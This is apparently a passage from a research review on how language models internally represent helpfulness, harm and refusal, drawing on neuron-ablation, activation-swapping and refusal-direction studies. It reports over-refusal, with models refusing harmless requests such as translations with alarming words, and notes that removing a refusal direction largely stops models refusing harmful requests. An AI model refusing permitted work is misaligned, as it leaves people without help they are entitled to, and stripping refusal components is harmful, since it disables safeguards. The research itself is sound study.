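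For each model, the team then found the neurons with the highest average activation on data for that model's objective and set them to zero. The harmlessness models lost 12 points of accuracy on harmlessness tasks and gained slightly on helpfulness tasks. The helpfulness models lost 7 points on helpfulness tasks and gained about 5 on harmlessness tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that these neurons support one objective and often suppress the other.

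Their results on XSTest suggest a simpler explanation. This test contains requests that a model should refuse and safe requests that merely contain alarming words:

| Reward model | Correct reply | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | Refusal | 98.7% | 71.2% |
| Harmlessness only | Answer | 5.8% | 32.8% |
| Helpfulness only | Refusal | 11.5% | 27.5% |
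| Helpfulness only | Answer | 91.4% | 70.1% |
| Mixed | Refusal | 86.1% | 52.4% |
| Mixed | Answer | 63.9% | 61.0% |

Removing the neurons moved every accuracy figure towards 50 per cent, which is what guessing between two replies would give, and bunched the scores closer to zero. Any damage that weakened a model's preferences would lower its accuracy where it was usually right and raise it where it was usually wrong. The neurons clearly carry the models' preferences, but these results are weak evidence that one objective's neurons suppress the other.

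The overlap of about one half between the two objectives' neurons is harder to explain away, since random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by only 30 per cent. Tanwar and Atanasova then removed the common neurons and each objective's own neurons separately from the mixed models:

| Neurons removed from the mixed models | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
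| Common to both objectives | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Harmlessness only | −1.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Helpfulness only | 0.0 points | −0.8 points |

An overlap of one half makes the shared group about twice as large as either of the others, which is probably not enough to explain the difference. If the mixed models kept a separate drive to avoid harm in the harmlessness-only neurons, removing those neurons should have lowered performance on harmlessness tasks much more than it did.

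In a final experiment, the team copied activations from the single-objective models into the shared neurons of the mixed model. A task scored 1 if the helpfulness and harmlessness activations changed the results in the same direction, and −1 if they changed them in opposite directions. The average score was −0.50 on the eight harmlessness tasks, compared with 0.38 for random neurons, and −0.04 on the helpfulness tasks, compared with 0.09. The two sets of activations therefore had fairly clearly opposing effects on the harmlessness tasks, but barely opposed each other on the helpfulness tasks.

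A network could hold separate drives even if those drives share many neurons. Suppose the signal for helpfulness raises two neurons, while the signal for harm raises the first and lowers the second. Removing either neuron damages both signals. But the patterns, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are at right angles, so a later layer could read each signal without interference. To test for drives of this kind, researchers would have to remove patterns instead of neurons.

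### Shared neurons in policies

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) did a similar experiment on policies. They used DPO to train versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma with about 7 billion parameters each, separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. They then ranked neurons by how much training had changed their activations. The rankings for the two objectives correlated closely with each other, and much less with the rankings for other abilities, such as reasoning.

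About 15,000 neurons ranked highly for both objectives. Copying the helpful Llama 2 policy's activations on these neurons into the harmless policy raised its helpfulness score by 9.3 points and its cost score by 9.7. The reverse swap lowered helpfulness by 3.5 points and cost by 12.9. The scores moved in the same directions in all three models.

These neurons may encode a single scale from refusing to answering. Training for helpfulness would then push the policy toward answering, and training for harmlessness would push it toward refusing. A policy trained on both could settle at a sensible point without having two drives to weigh.

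Chen and colleagues swapped activations between separate policies, so their results don't show how a single policy trained for both objectives would represent them. Their training method could only rescale the activations of existing neurons, which may have made the two objectives more likely to depend on the same neurons. They acknowledge that the effect of ordinary training, which changes all the parameters, is unknown.

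*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reached a compatible result by comparing the changes that helpful and harmful fine-tuning made to a model's parameters. The changes overlapped strongly, and the researchers found no evidence of a separate set of directions for safety.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Research on directions gives more support for separate components. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues found that one direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal in each chat model they studied. Adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it largely stopped the model from refusing harmful ones. Later researchers often assumed that this direction represented harm.

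That assumption was probably wrong. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the internal state of versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 at the end of the user's request and again just before the reply, after some formatting tokens. When a model refused a harmless request, its internal state at the end of the request resembled its state for other harmless requests, but just before the reply it resembled its state for harmful requests it had refused.

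Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction from the earlier position and a refusal direction from the later one. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was about 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular. Adding either direction could cause refusals, so the team needed a task in which the two would have different effects. They asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

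This is good causal evidence that a policy can represent harm separately from its decision to refuse. But the fourth premise requires a separation between avoiding harm and helping. Estimating harm and refusing are both part of avoiding harm, and Zhao and colleagues did not look for an estimate within the policy of how useful an answer would be.

The refusals of harmless requests are also hard to reconcile with the premise. If a model detects little harm but still refuses, something other than a weighted estimate of harm must contribute to the refusal. Zhao and colleagues suggest that superficial features of a request can trigger a refusal.

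### Different reasons for the same refusal

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, for example because a request is incomplete or needs abilities they lack. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted directions for 11 sets of refusals, including safety refusals. Most pairs of directions in Gemma 2 9B had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, so they were clearly different. Yet strengthening any of them had almost the same effect on how often the model refused. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal.

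Refusals of harmful and benign requests rose together. In a formula fitted to the model's choices, this would appear as a change in the constant term. If the intervention had increased the weight on harm, refusals should have risen mainly for harmful requests. The refusal direction therefore seems to represent the decision reached after any weighing.

That decision has more structure behind it. Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, only a few of them active at once. They found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal, along with others specific to particular kinds. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) split the refusal direction in the same Gemma model into two components, one associated with harmful requests and one with requests about the model itself. Weakening either component mainly affected its own kind of refusal.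 Separate drives should be selective in this way, but both components favour refusing. The labels are also loose, since only 3 of the 15 strongest features in the harm component directly concerned harm.

If excessive caution came from giving harm too much weight, mistaken refusals should involve the same direction in the model's representations as correct ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with safe tasks that contained alarming text, such as translating a question about making a toxic gas. The directions for mistaken and correct refusals had a cosine similarity of only 0.41. The direction for mistaken refusals also varied from task to task, whereas correct refusals largely shared one direction.

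Some of the model's caution may therefore be habits tied to particular tasks. The evidence is limited, because all 48 mistaken refusals in the main dataset came from translation and sentiment analysis. The team also looked for individual parts of the network that controlled the decision to refuse, including attention heads, which move information between tokens. Replacing the output of one head reversed at most 3 of 49 mistaken refusals and none of 10 correct ones. If the network weighs helping against harm, it probably does not do so in any single attention head.

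The network could also use a gate. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) cites 2025 research on how models handle questions of fact. In that account, models decline to answer by default, and features that recognise the person or thing in question suppress this default. The suppression could work as a switch, or it could be additive, with recognition always subtracting the same amount from the log odds of declining. To find out which, researchers would have to change the recognition signal together with another reason for declining.

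The same kind of joint test would be the most informative for helpfulness and harm, but none of these studies found separate estimates of both in one policy and then changed them individually and together. The test would be especially useful on copies of a model trained under different combination rules. If the copies had learned their rules internally, the effects of the two changes on the log odds should add in a copy trained on a weighted sum. In a copy trained on the minimum, raising the helpfulness estimate should have no effect whenever harmlessness is the lower score.
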